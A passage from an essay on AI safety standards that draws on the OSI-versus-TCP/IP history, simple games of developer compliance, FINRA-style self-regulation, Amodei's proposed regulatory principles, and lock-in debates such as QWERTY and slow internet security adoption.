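Bachman had worried from the start about getting ten computer companies, ten telephone companies and experts from ten countries to agree. They never agreed on some points, including whether to use datagrams, which the computer engineers wanted, or virtual circuits, which the telephone engineers wanted. OSI included both, which made it bigger and more complicated. Crocker (2026), a veteran of the internet side who contributed to the same mailing-list discussion as Day, says that OSI included everything any participant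 wanted, while the internet included only what all its participants wanted.

Nearly everyone nevertheless supported OSI. IBM, Digital Equipment and Honeywell invested heavily in it. General Motors wanted it because its factories and suppliers used largely incompatible machines. The European Economic Community and many national governments backed it, and the US government, which had paid for TCP/IP, eventually did too. In 1985 the National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move to OSI, and the department accepted. In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy only computers that used OSI, starting in August 1990.

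But suppliers struggled to turn the OSI standards into products. According to Bucknall and colleagues, OSI was so complex that separate implementations had trouble working together. Brian Carpenter, who ran networks for physicists, needed it around 1989 for experiments at a new particle collider, but it wasn't ready. He gave a talk that year called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. *Quantifying OSI* (Malamud, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Crocker recalls a running joke that OSI was always two years away. At a 1990 conference, a speaker acknowledged the joke and promised OSI for 1992.

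TCP/IP was already running. ARPA had subsidised researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix. Companies could use TCP/IP for free, while ISO sold individual paper copies of the OSI standards. Marine, of SRI International, which ran a program to count the computers on the internet, cites counts of 213 in August 1981, 28,174 in December 1987 and 727,000 in January 1992. By then many of the ISO committees were using TCP/IP email to coordinate their work on OSI, its intended replacement.

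People who were there still argue about why OSI failed. Russell blames its openness, because the rules let any interested party join and therefore obstruct. IBM's representatives, for instance, skilfully steered the discussion to suit the company's business. In *The Great Debate*, Karl Auerbach remembers OSI as less open. His small company considered joining the committees, but the fees seemed designed for firms the size of IBM. Day says that in the United States people only had to turn up to take part, and that ISO's voting rules helped to get round IBM when it was stalling. Day thinks OSI was doomed once ISO decided to work with the telephone monopolies.

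In *OSI*, Chiappa (2013) thinks Russell makes a little too much of the standards process. TCP/IP had a head start, and people gain more from joining a larger network. This explains well why OSI couldn't catch up, but not why it was so late.

### What the victory proves

The history is good evidence for building things before standardising them. It is little help in judging whether private standards work better than regulation, because OSI was itself a voluntary, private standard that ISO's committees wrote by consensus. Mueller and Yoo are careful to use OSI only as a warning against standardising too early.

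TCP/IP's specifications date from September 1981, more than four years before the IETF existed, so the IETF's rough consensus did not produce them. Sullivan (2026), summarising a book by Russell (2014), says that TCP/IP's designers had to satisfy only one customer, the US Defense Department, while OSI had to reconcile many parties with competing interests. Russell titled one chapter of the book *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*. Internet Hall of Fame (2015) gives steady funding from ARPA and the National Science Foundation throughout the 1980s as one reason the internet prevailed.

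The Defense Department could also give orders. Computers on the ARPANET used an older protocol, the Network Control Program (NCP), which was unsuited to the radio and satellite networks that ARPA wanted to connect. *NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) set 1 January 1983 as the date for a complete switch to TCP/IP. Each organisation had to convert its own machines, and in the meantime a few relay computers would pass email and files between the two systems.

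Nobody called for a hum, the IETF's informal test of consensus, on the ARPANET's switch from NCP to TCP/IP. Cerf (2009), in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, recalls that the network's managers turned NCP off twice during 1982 to show that they could. That December, Wactlar (1982), in *Arpanet Protocol Thread*, warned colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University that computers without the new protocol would "effectively go off of the network". Braden (2013), in *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet*, believes that the Defense Communications Agency, which ran the network, enforced the switch by disabling the link that NCP used. Chiappa (2018), in *Grace Hopper, Unix epoch, ARPAnet converted to TCP/IP*, says that a few sites got temporary exemptions.

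Defenders of the internet's methods can reasonably answer, as Crocker does, that decisions weren't centralized even though funding was. The funders sometimes asserted themselves at important moments, but day to day the work depended on agreement among very independent people, who published their documents freely and tended to try designs out in prototypes. The order to switch to TCP/IP also came late. Cerf had spent almost five years getting it onto as many operating systems as possible, and he began pushing for a compulsory switch only after programmers had finished those versions and tested many of them together. Postel estimated that the switch would affect about 250 computers.

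The Commerce Department's order to buy OSI failed despite the purchasing power of the whole federal government, probably because so few OSI products were worth buying. A government order can apparently speed up the adoption of a standard that already works but can't rescue one that doesn't. This fits Mueller and Yoo's argument fairly well. They want government to help underrepresented groups take part, police unfair conduct inside standards bodies and maintain the threat of regulation.

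The example of TCP/IP is harder to apply to AI safety. TCP/IP won because it connected computers, and its users could see whether it did. Much of the harm from an unsafe AI model may fall on people who never chose to use it. The internet's early users also tolerated poor security. Bucknall and colleagues point out that TCP/IP had no way to verify where a packet came from, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted computer, but the network still grew enormously.

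The process also matters more for safety standards. Purvy replies to Day that having all the stakeholders present "does absolutely nothing to create a successful result". That is a strong argument when anyone can test the result themselves. When outsiders can't easily tell whether a safety test is any good, they have to rely more on who wrote it and how, and a small group of contractors with one customer would be a poor model for writing such tests.

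The speakers on OSHA at Narayanan and colleagues' workshop explained that consensus bodies play a critical role in creating the agency's safety standards, which aren't meant to be novel. This supports Mueller and Yoo's view that consensus bodies should work out the details. But employers have to follow OSHA's standards because Congress gave the agency power to enforce them.

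## The case for public authority

OSHA can fine an employer who ignores its standards. People who want public authority over frontier AI think its safety standards need the same enforcement, because a company that follows a safety standard pays the cost while much of the benefit goes to others. They expect companies to skip a safety rule once it becomes expensive, even though companies adopt the IETF's protocols voluntarily.

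### Connecting products and limiting harm

The case for public authority draws on a distinction in *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000), which sorts standards by the externality they address, meaning the effect that one party's choice has on others. Someone who joins a telephone network makes it more useful to everybody already on it. This network externality creates a coordination problem, in which each person wants to do whatever the others do. Factories that pollute a shared river face a prisoners' dilemma instead. They would all be better off with cleaner water, but each saves money by leaving the clean-up to the rest.

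Abbott and Snidal also separate physical effects from the effects of government policy. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, apply the four resulting categories to AI:

- Some standards make products fit together, as a common gauge does for railway track.
- Some make it easier for organisations to deal with each other, such as shared licences for open-source models.
- Some limit the harm that one party does to another, as pollution limits do. AI safety standards belong here.
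- Some deal with one government's rules affecting people elsewhere, for instance when a foreign company follows EU rules outside the EU.

Roberts and Ziosi say that companies readily adopt standards that let products work together, because these open up markets for them. Standards that limit harm usually need a push from regulators, customers or concern for reputation. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, mainly about fairness in language models, and heard that few companies were adopting the international standards, except for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. Weak incentives were only part of the explanation, because industry groups and government institutes were also publishing documents with much of the same content. Nobody publishes data on who follows which standard, so the interviews are about the best evidence available.

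A single document can contain rules that all developers gain from following and rules that some would rather not follow. SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, is meant to write rules for reporting incidents. Developers would all gain from using the same form, much as they gain from a common protocol. But a developer that has just had an embarrassing incident would rather not report it.

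### Two games between developers

Simple games show why this matters. Two hypothetical developers, A and B, are choosing between formats X and Y for a protocol that lets their AI agents exchange messages. The payoffs are made up, and higher is better. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| Protocol | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses X | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A uses Y | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If A expects B to use X, A gets 3 from using X and nothing from using Y. B reasons the same way, so once they have settled on a format, neither gains by switching alone. A standards body only has to get both of them to expect the same format, and it doesn't need to fine anybody.

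Now suppose the standard tells each developer to spend a month testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

| Safety | B complies | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both companies comply with the standard, they compete on equal terms and the public trusts their products. If only one complies, the other releases a month earlier, wins customers and still benefits from the public's trust in its more cautious rival. If neither complies, neither is delayed, but accidents damage the whole industry.

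If B complies, A gets 3 for complying and 4 for skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 for complying and 1 for skipping. Skipping is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying. Even if they agreed that the standard was excellent and signed it, each would still do better by skipping the test.

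A penalty of 2 for skipping changes this. It reduces a lone skipper's payoff from 4 to 2, and each developer's payoff when both skip from 1 to −1. If B complies, A now gets 3 by complying and 2 by skipping; if B skips, A gets 0 by complying and −1 by skipping. Each developer now does better by complying whatever the other does, so both comply and get 3, and neither incurs the penalty.

Any penalty above 1 would work, because skipping gains a developer 1 in either case. But this assumes that the enforcer catches every developer that skips. If it catches only half of them, a penalty of 2 averages out to 1 per skipper and no longer changes the choice. If it catches a quarter, the penalty has to be more than 4. Poor safety tests and limited access to models make skipping harder to catch, so they weaken a law as well as a voluntary scheme.

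One objection is that real developers play this game repeatedly. Suppose each complies until the other skips, and from then on always skips. A developer that skips gains 1 today but loses 2 in every later round. If a point in the next round is worth a fraction *d* of a point now, complying is at least as good as skipping when 2*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1, which means *d* must be at least one third. Even fairly impatient companies could keep this agreement without a law. But they would have to notice when a rival skipped, which is hard if the rival uses a model only internally. They would also have to believe that a lead gained by skipping wouldn't last, and some AI developers fear it would.

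Reputation could help too. In the safety game, a reward worth more than 1 for complying would work as well as a penalty. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract better staff and others copy them. Whenever a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that after a few of these conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of the company's own strategy, but companies do sometimes restrain themselves. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) reports that Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once blocked real-time facial recognition on police body cameras.

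Reputation works less well when outsiders can't see the practice or don't care enough to switch suppliers. Websites were free to ignore Do Not Track, a browser setting that sent them a request not to track people across the web, and reputation did little to make them honor it.

The safety game also assumes, optimistically, that developers are better off when both comply than when both skip. Suppose instead that the harm falls almost entirely on outsiders, and that each developer gets 3.5 when both skip. The developers would then prefer no standard. An industry body with perfect enforcement wouldn't help, because its members would have no reason to write a demanding rule. Somebody who answers to the outsiders would have to set the standard as well as enforce it.

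### Where the penalty could come from

Legislators can make a voluntary standard compulsory by referring to it in law. Roberts and Ziosi say that governments do this widely because it saves them from writing complicated specifications themselves. The penalty still has to be large enough to deter violations. The maximum fine in California's SB 53, $1 million per violation, is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for the large developers with the heaviest duties, and one of them might be willing to pay that to release a model a month early. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic proposed a federal bill in June 2026 with penalties that would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

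The EU's presumption of conformity works mostly by making compliance easier, since a developer that follows an officially cited standard doesn't have to build its own case that it meets the law. The penalty for non-compliance comes from the AI Act itself. Roberts and Ziosi add that many of the European standards derive from ISO and IEC documents, so text that an international committee agreed by consensus can gain legal weight in Europe.

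Governments can also use their spending to encourage compliance with standards. Buthe (2010), in *Standards for Global Markets*, notes that large buyers, including government agencies, may demand compliance with a standard before they place an order. A developer that skipped the standard would lose those sales. But the loss is limited to the government's share of its business, and a developer might comply only for the models it sells to the government. Federal purchasing power also failed to rescue OSI in the early 1990s.

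Private buyers sometimes enforce standards too. Roberts and Ziosi describe the "New Walmart Effect", in which a company with a large market share changes its suppliers' behavior by demanding certificates from them. They doubt this will work as well for AI, because developers sell general-purpose models to customers in nearly every industry and no single customer has that much influence. SAFA plans to certify auditors, but a certificate only matters to a developer if customers refuse to buy without it.

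Insurers could penalise developers that skip a recognised test by charging them more or refusing cover. This depends on the law making developers pay for the harm they cause, since otherwise they have little to insure. Insurers would also have to estimate how much a test reduces the risk. They can make such estimates for house fires because they have records of many fires, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes.

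Mueller and Yoo, who favour voluntary standards, want the government to hold companies to their promises. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that claims to follow a standard and doesn't. This discourages false claims, but it doesn't apply to a developer that never promised to follow the standard.

Private companies can also impose penalties. Browser makers helped spread HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's main protocol, by warning people about sites that didn't use it. They could do this because nearly everyone reaches the web through a browser. But frontier AI developers often sell directly to customers, and a cloud company that could act as a gatekeeper may itself be a frontier developer, as Google is.

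### What FINRA has and SAFA lacks

FINRA, the model for SAFA, is a private body, but its power to police stockbrokers comes from statute. The Maloney Act of 1938 amended the Securities Exchange Act to let brokers' associations register with the SEC and police their own members. A firm that deals in shares with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion puts it out of that business, which in the safety game would be a penalty far above 1.

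The SEC also supervises FINRA. It reviews FINRA's rules, can change them and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. The law forbids rules that restrict competition more than necessary, which gives small brokers some protection if large ones try to use FINRA against them.

SAFA would have neither the statute nor the supervisor that FINRA has. A developer could leave and keep selling the same models to the same customers. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that SAFA is unlikely to get an equivalent while Congress is deadlocked and the administration resists slowing AI down. The claim that self-regulation works only with such oversight may be too strong, since exchanges and brokers had private rules before the SEC existed. But those rules are not an encouraging precedent, because Congress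 created the SEC after the crash of 1929.

Other critics have objected to self-regulation in general. Stan reports that Bill Gates called it insufficient for AI and that Nick Clegg, formerly of Meta, argued against leaving regulation to the labs. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman as saying there was "no path forward without regulation". Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development.

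US government leaders have mostly disagreed. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) also reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump adviser David Sacks told him to go ahead, since Anthropic was the frontier, and to stop pretending to need permission. That is a fair reply to a company with a lead long enough to slow down and stay ahead, but it amounts to telling a company with close rivals to slow down alone.

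On 29 September the leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary and supposedly "morally binding" agreement to regulate themselves. It appears to approve regular meetings at which the companies set safety standards. That approval matters to them because they have called antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, the main obstacle to working together on safety. The next morning the FTC's chairman, who had attended the signing, revealed that the agency was investigating several of the signatories.

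Trump had also threatened the companies with the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. Austin concludes that the administration can approve self-regulation it likes and reserve antitrust enforcement for coordination it dislikes. The government might therefore punish developers for complying with a safety standard that required a delay. With a statute, developers could at least know in advance which choice would be penalized.

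### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei runs one of the companies planning SAFA and also wants a law that goes well beyond it. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026, because even if most developers operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what the law would do:

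1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test every frontier model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
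3. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access that an employee has.
4. A "speed limit" would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

VandeHei and Allen put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Amodei doesn't want a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable in the essay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei thinks a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could pass stricter rules in most areas.

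The second principle would add what SAFA lacks. A developer that failed a test could lose the right to sell its model, which would cost more than any fine in SB 53. The principle also applies to models that a company never releases, and rivals would find it hardest to spot a skipped test on those models.

Anthropic has started to follow some of these principles on its own. It has let in embedded evaluators. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, given that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones.

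The mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14 days absurdly short. In an earlier post, he had compared Amodei's plans to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises the comparison so that the driver slows only to 85 km/h.

Still, the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is roughly what the safety game would predict. A developer that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so it offers a short wait. It can accept a much longer one if the law makes everybody wait. Häggström could reply that even 90 days would be too little. The game can't be used to settle that, because it models whether developers comply with a standard, not whether the standard is strict enough.

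A US law would also leave out developers in other countries. Amodei would combine domestic regulation with controls that keep advanced chips from China, block Chinese remote access to data centres and protect American models from theft and copying. These controls are meant to preserve enough of a lead for American companies to absorb the delay caused by regulation. If they failed, the United States could end up as the lone complier. Abbott and Snidal would match the level of government to the reach of the problem, which here points to an international agreement. Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, has endorsed the British prime minister's call for one.

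### Who would control the regulator

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially a lab that sells a single family of models. Businesses that customise many small models would have to pay repeatedly. Sacks is right about the unequal burden if the rules apply to everyone, since a $5 million audit would take 0.05% of a company's revenue if it brings in $10 billion, but half if it brings in $10 million.

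Legislators could exempt small companies, but much depends on where they set the threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes Sacks's complaint in October about a bill that Anthropic had reportedly drafted. The bill would have treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, a tenth of California's threshold. Sacks accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but thought that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. That seems likely if computing power keeps getting cheaper and nobody raises the threshold. But a generous exemption would let more developers skip the tests, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

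People who want regulation share some of this suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The worry is reasonable, but public agencies aren't the only bodies companies can capture. If large companies can influence a regulator that must follow public procedures, they should find it easier to influence a body they founded and pay for.

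Governments also have interests of their own. Mueller and Yoo cite the Clipper Chip, the US government's attempt in the 1990s to standardise encryption hardware that would let law enforcement read people's messages. Few people adopted it, a researcher found serious security flaws, and the government soon gave up. An AI regulator might likewise use safety standards to conduct surveillance or to punish companies that annoy the president.

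Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks this last danger rules out an AI agency. The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, and Gadinis says every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has since answered to the White House. Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet department, Senator John Thune wants an office that can block releases, and the Treasury wants a version of FINRA. Gadinis objects that under each plan, the president could fire the official in charge. The SEC has the same problem, so putting SAFA under it would not make SAFA politically independent.

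Gadinis proposes copying the way accountants write international standards. Professional bodies set up a committee in London in 1973, and it ran as a club for 25 years. Then the SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 it became a board of full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew their salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

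This design is good for keeping both the industry and the president away from the text of a standard, but it is weaker as an argument for doing without public authority. The accountants reformed because the SEC had something they wanted, and companies follow the resulting standards because governments require it. An AI board would need similar pressure, though not necessarily from Washington. The European Commission can refuse to give a standard legal effect under the AI Act. California could decide which bodies' work counts as "industry-consensus best practices" under SB 53, and exclude SAFA until its founders gave up control of it.

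## Whether early choices harden, and when to set a standard

Regulators and industry bodies both have to decide when to set a rule. If they wait, companies may build so much on unsafe practices that changing them becomes very expensive. If they act early, they may write a bad rule that they can't get rid of. Both worries assume that early choices last, and the evidence for that is mixed.

### Two views on timing

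Bucknall and colleagues argue for acting early, at least on security. Writing in October 2026 about protocols for AI agents, they say that security left out at the start gets harder to add as more people adopt the protocol. Engineers have to change a running system without interrupting it, and keeping the new version compatible with old ones can give attackers a way in. There are also economic obstacles. A firm that adopts a secure protocol may gain very little until other firms do the same. Buyers used to a cheap insecure product may also refuse to pay more for a safe one, even if they would have paid that price had it been the only product on offer.

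Their main example is the early internet. In the 1970s it linked a small group of academics who trusted one another, and hardly anyone expected the public to use it from home. Some users did not want strong security, because it would get in the way of sharing information and would probably be futile among people clever enough to break it. In November 1988, a Cornell graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. It disabled more than 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected.

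Roberts and Ziosi argued in June 2025 that formal bodies such as ISO should work on "trailing-edge" issues, where practitioners already know what works, and leave "leading-edge" ones, such as new ways of testing models, to quicker organisations. Fairness, the subject of their interviews, illustrates the difference. Researchers know several ways to reduce bias in a system that sorts job applicants into two piles, including rebalancing the data, adjusting the training and correcting the results. But a language model writes free text for thousands of purposes, and experts don't agree on how to tell whether it represents the world fairly, so a body that decides by consensus has no agreed answer to standardise. Interviewees also worried that certificates for language models would quickly go out of date.

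Roberts and Ziosi therefore separate standards, which set out rules and processes, from specifications, which give detailed technical requirements. ISO could set the process for evaluating a model, and a group such as MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, could specify the tests. They considered letting newer bodies replace ISO altogether, as the IETF did for internet standards, but decided against it because safety standards need outside pressure and ISO already has links to governments and certifiers. They also doubt that ISO should just speed up, because that would weaken its consensus process and still leave it slower than a consortium.

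The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Roberts and Ziosi also want somebody to work on frontier AI now. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that an informal document can become the standard if enough people use it. If a consortium writes the first tests for dangerous abilities, those tests may become the standard years before ISO considers the subject ready for one.

Fairness may also be unusually hard to standardise. One interviewee said that a system built around a US rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in hiring would be illegal in the UK. Governments are more likely to agree that a model shouldn't help someone make a biological weapon, but that agreement doesn't give them a way to test whether a model would.

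### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the underlying problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can control it fairly easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Bucknall and colleagues mainly fear acting too late, while Roberts and Ziosi mainly fear acting on too little knowledge.

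Genus and Stirling think that people cite the Collingridge dilemma much more often than they engage with his remedies. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to favour technologies they could correct later, to keep several options open, and to choose designs that still perform tolerably after a mistake. For instance, a system of many small units is easier to change than a few enormous ones that depend on expensive, specialised equipment. People can also avoid some big mistakes by studying similar decisions about other technologies, even without experience of the new one.

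*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that over forty years industrial democracies have managed many risks well despite the dilemma. Some new technologies cause harm in familiar ways. A new kind of factory, for example, still emits pollutants that regulators know how to measure. Nuclear power and aviation are harder to analyse because serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes, but engineers can build in several layers of protection, and competent organisations run the equipment. The article predicts more trouble from newly discovered kinds of harm, risks that depend on how people react to a technology, and broad, loosely defined capabilities.

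Frontier AI fits that list of difficult cases rather well. It shares one advantage with nuclear power, since only a few companies train the most capable models. This helps less once people can download a model and run it themselves.

The article also accepts that regulation usually comes late. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before starting to clean them up. The article counts such a delay as a success only if the environment can withstand it without sudden collapse or permanent damage. People who would wait for better evidence on AI must similarly assume that the first serious accident will be small enough to learn from.

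### How a small lead becomes permanent

Collingridge's dilemma doesn't explain why control becomes so difficult. The economist Brian Arthur supplied one mechanism, lock-in, in which an early choice persists because switching has become too expensive, even if a better option exists. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) is the best-known version. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), sets out the same idea.

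Suppose that people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B, both of which improve as more people use them. Half of the newcomers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and nobody can predict the order in which they will arrive. Each person chooses once and sticks with the choice. With made-up numbers, the payoffs could look like this:

| Newcomer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
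|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + number of A users | 8 + number of B users |
| Prefers B | 8 + number of A users | 10 + number of B users |

The first newcomer picks their favourite, because 10 is more than 8. Now suppose A has six users and B has three. Someone who prefers B would get 8 + 6 = 14 from A and only 10 + 3 = 13 from B, so they choose A. This happens whenever A leads by more than 2 users, because the lead then outweighs the 2 points they lose by not choosing their favourite. Likewise, people who prefer A choose B once B leads by more than 2. If the lead is exactly 2, the payoffs are equal, and we can assume people choose their favourite.

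While the lead is 2 or less, it moves up or down at random, as if by coin toss. Once it reaches 3, everyone picks the leader and the lead can only grow. With these numbers, reaching 3 takes nine arrivals on average and at least three. Someone who knew all the payoffs could predict that one technology would take over the market, but would have only an even chance of guessing which.

Changing course also gets more expensive with time. When A leads by 3, a subsidy of just over 1 is enough to persuade the next person who prefers B to choose B. After another hundred people choose A, it leads by 103, and the subsidy must exceed 101. Arthur concluded that small subsidies can't rescue a technology that the market has shut out, while large ones may drive out the current leader.

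The market can't have chosen badly in this example, since A and B are equally good. But suppose that everybody has the same tastes, and gets 10 plus the number of people already using A from A, or 8 plus twice the number already using B from B. The first person picks A, which makes A even more attractive to the second, and B never gets any users. The eleventh person gets 20 from A, but would have got 28 from B if the first ten had all picked B.

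Arthur thought the most common real case was simpler. People adopt a technology for sound reasons, but by the time conditions change, too many users and machines depend on it to replace it easily. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of Britain's railways. The early internet's protocols also fit this pattern. They suited academics who trusted one another, and they remained in use when strangers arrived.

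The model depends on each extra user making the technology more valuable. If this benefit levels off, two technologies can share the market. If a technology gets more expensive as it spreads, as hydropower does once builders have used the best dam sites, an early lead does not become permanent. Before applying the model to a safety standard, we need to know whether a company that follows the standard gains when others follow it too.

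### The dispute over QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the most famous example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys on his prototype to stop its typebars from jamming, and Remington's mechanics more or less finished the QWERTY layout in 1873. By 1880 there were only about 5,000 of these machines in the United States. Better engineering soon fixed the jamming, and some rival typewriters had a more sensible layout, with ten letters in the main row that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those rivals began offering QWERTY as well.

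David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was first learned on Remington's keyboard. Employers wanted typewriters that typists already knew how to use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Each QWERTY machine an office bought therefore made QWERTY a better choice for the next typist. Retraining typists was expensive, but manufacturers could change their keys quite cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

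David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system. They suggested that retraining typists on a layout designed by August Dvorak would pay for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. They retold the story for a wider audience in *Typing Errors* (1996), published in Reason.

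The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards and given another 18 more practice on QWERTY. The Dvorak group's speed went up by 75% and the QWERTY group's by 28%. But the report measured the Dvorak gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY gain from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis worked out that averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

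A US government study in 1956 gave the opposite result. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speeds on Dvorak's layout. They then improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists who received extra training at the same time. This was a small study of people who already knew QWERTY, so it is weak evidence about which layout a beginner should learn. David could also reply that the cost of retraining is part of the theory. Still, the critics discredited the main evidence that a much better keyboard had lost to QWERTY.

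They also found that QWERTY had faced real competition. In 1889 the typist Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. More recently, the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tried to produce lock-in to an inferior product in the laboratory. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that the pair found no examples and concluded that the danger was mostly theoretical.

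QWERTY is therefore a poor example of a market making a bad choice. But the critics' wider argument relies on entrepreneurs, who can make money by helping customers switch from an inferior product. This incentive works less well for safety, because a customer may not pay much for a product whose main advantage is protecting other people.

### Four repairs to the internet

The internet is better evidence than the keyboard that early choices harden, since hardly anyone disputes that an encrypted web page is more secure than an unencrypted one. Bucknall and colleagues discuss four improvements that spread slowly after the IETF published them.

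| Improvement | What it does | Published | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | Provides many more internet addresses than the older IPv4 | 1998 | About 50% of Google's users in March 2026 |
| HTTPS | Encrypts traffic between a browser and a website | 2000 | Half of the most popular sites still used unencrypted HTTP by default in 2017; 95–99% of Chrome's page visits used HTTPS by 2020 |
| DNSSEC | Lets a computer check that the address it receives for a site's name is genuine | 2005 | Below 10% |
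| RPKI | Lets networks check who is entitled to announce a route to a set of addresses | 2012 | Recently reached 50% |

HTTPS is the clearest success. The web's original protocol, HTTP, had no encryption. Netscape was already developing a way to add it when the IETF published HTTP/1.0 in 1996, so the secure option came only a few years after the insecure one. For a long time mostly financial sites used it, because the payment card industry required it. To use it, other sites had to buy a certificate that was notoriously difficult to set up, and they lost very little by going without.

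Three things changed this. A service called Let's Encrypt made certificates free and much easier to get. Browsers began to warn people about insecure sites. The US government told all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April* reports that progress has levelled off since 2020. To deal with the remaining sites, Google's security engineers announced in *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users for permission before first opening any public site without HTTPS.

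This history suggests that having a secure option early isn't enough. Engineers had one ready by 2000, but website owners could ignore it, and much of the web stayed unencrypted for nearly two decades. Making encryption the default while the web was still small might have helped, although in the 1990s this would have meant asking every hobbyist with a web page to buy and install a certificate.

IPv6 was mainly a response to a shortage of addresses, the same problem that led to the IETF's revolt in 1992. It doesn't work directly with IPv4, so early adopters bore the cost of running both. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users on IPv6 passed half on 28 March 2026, reaching 50.10%.

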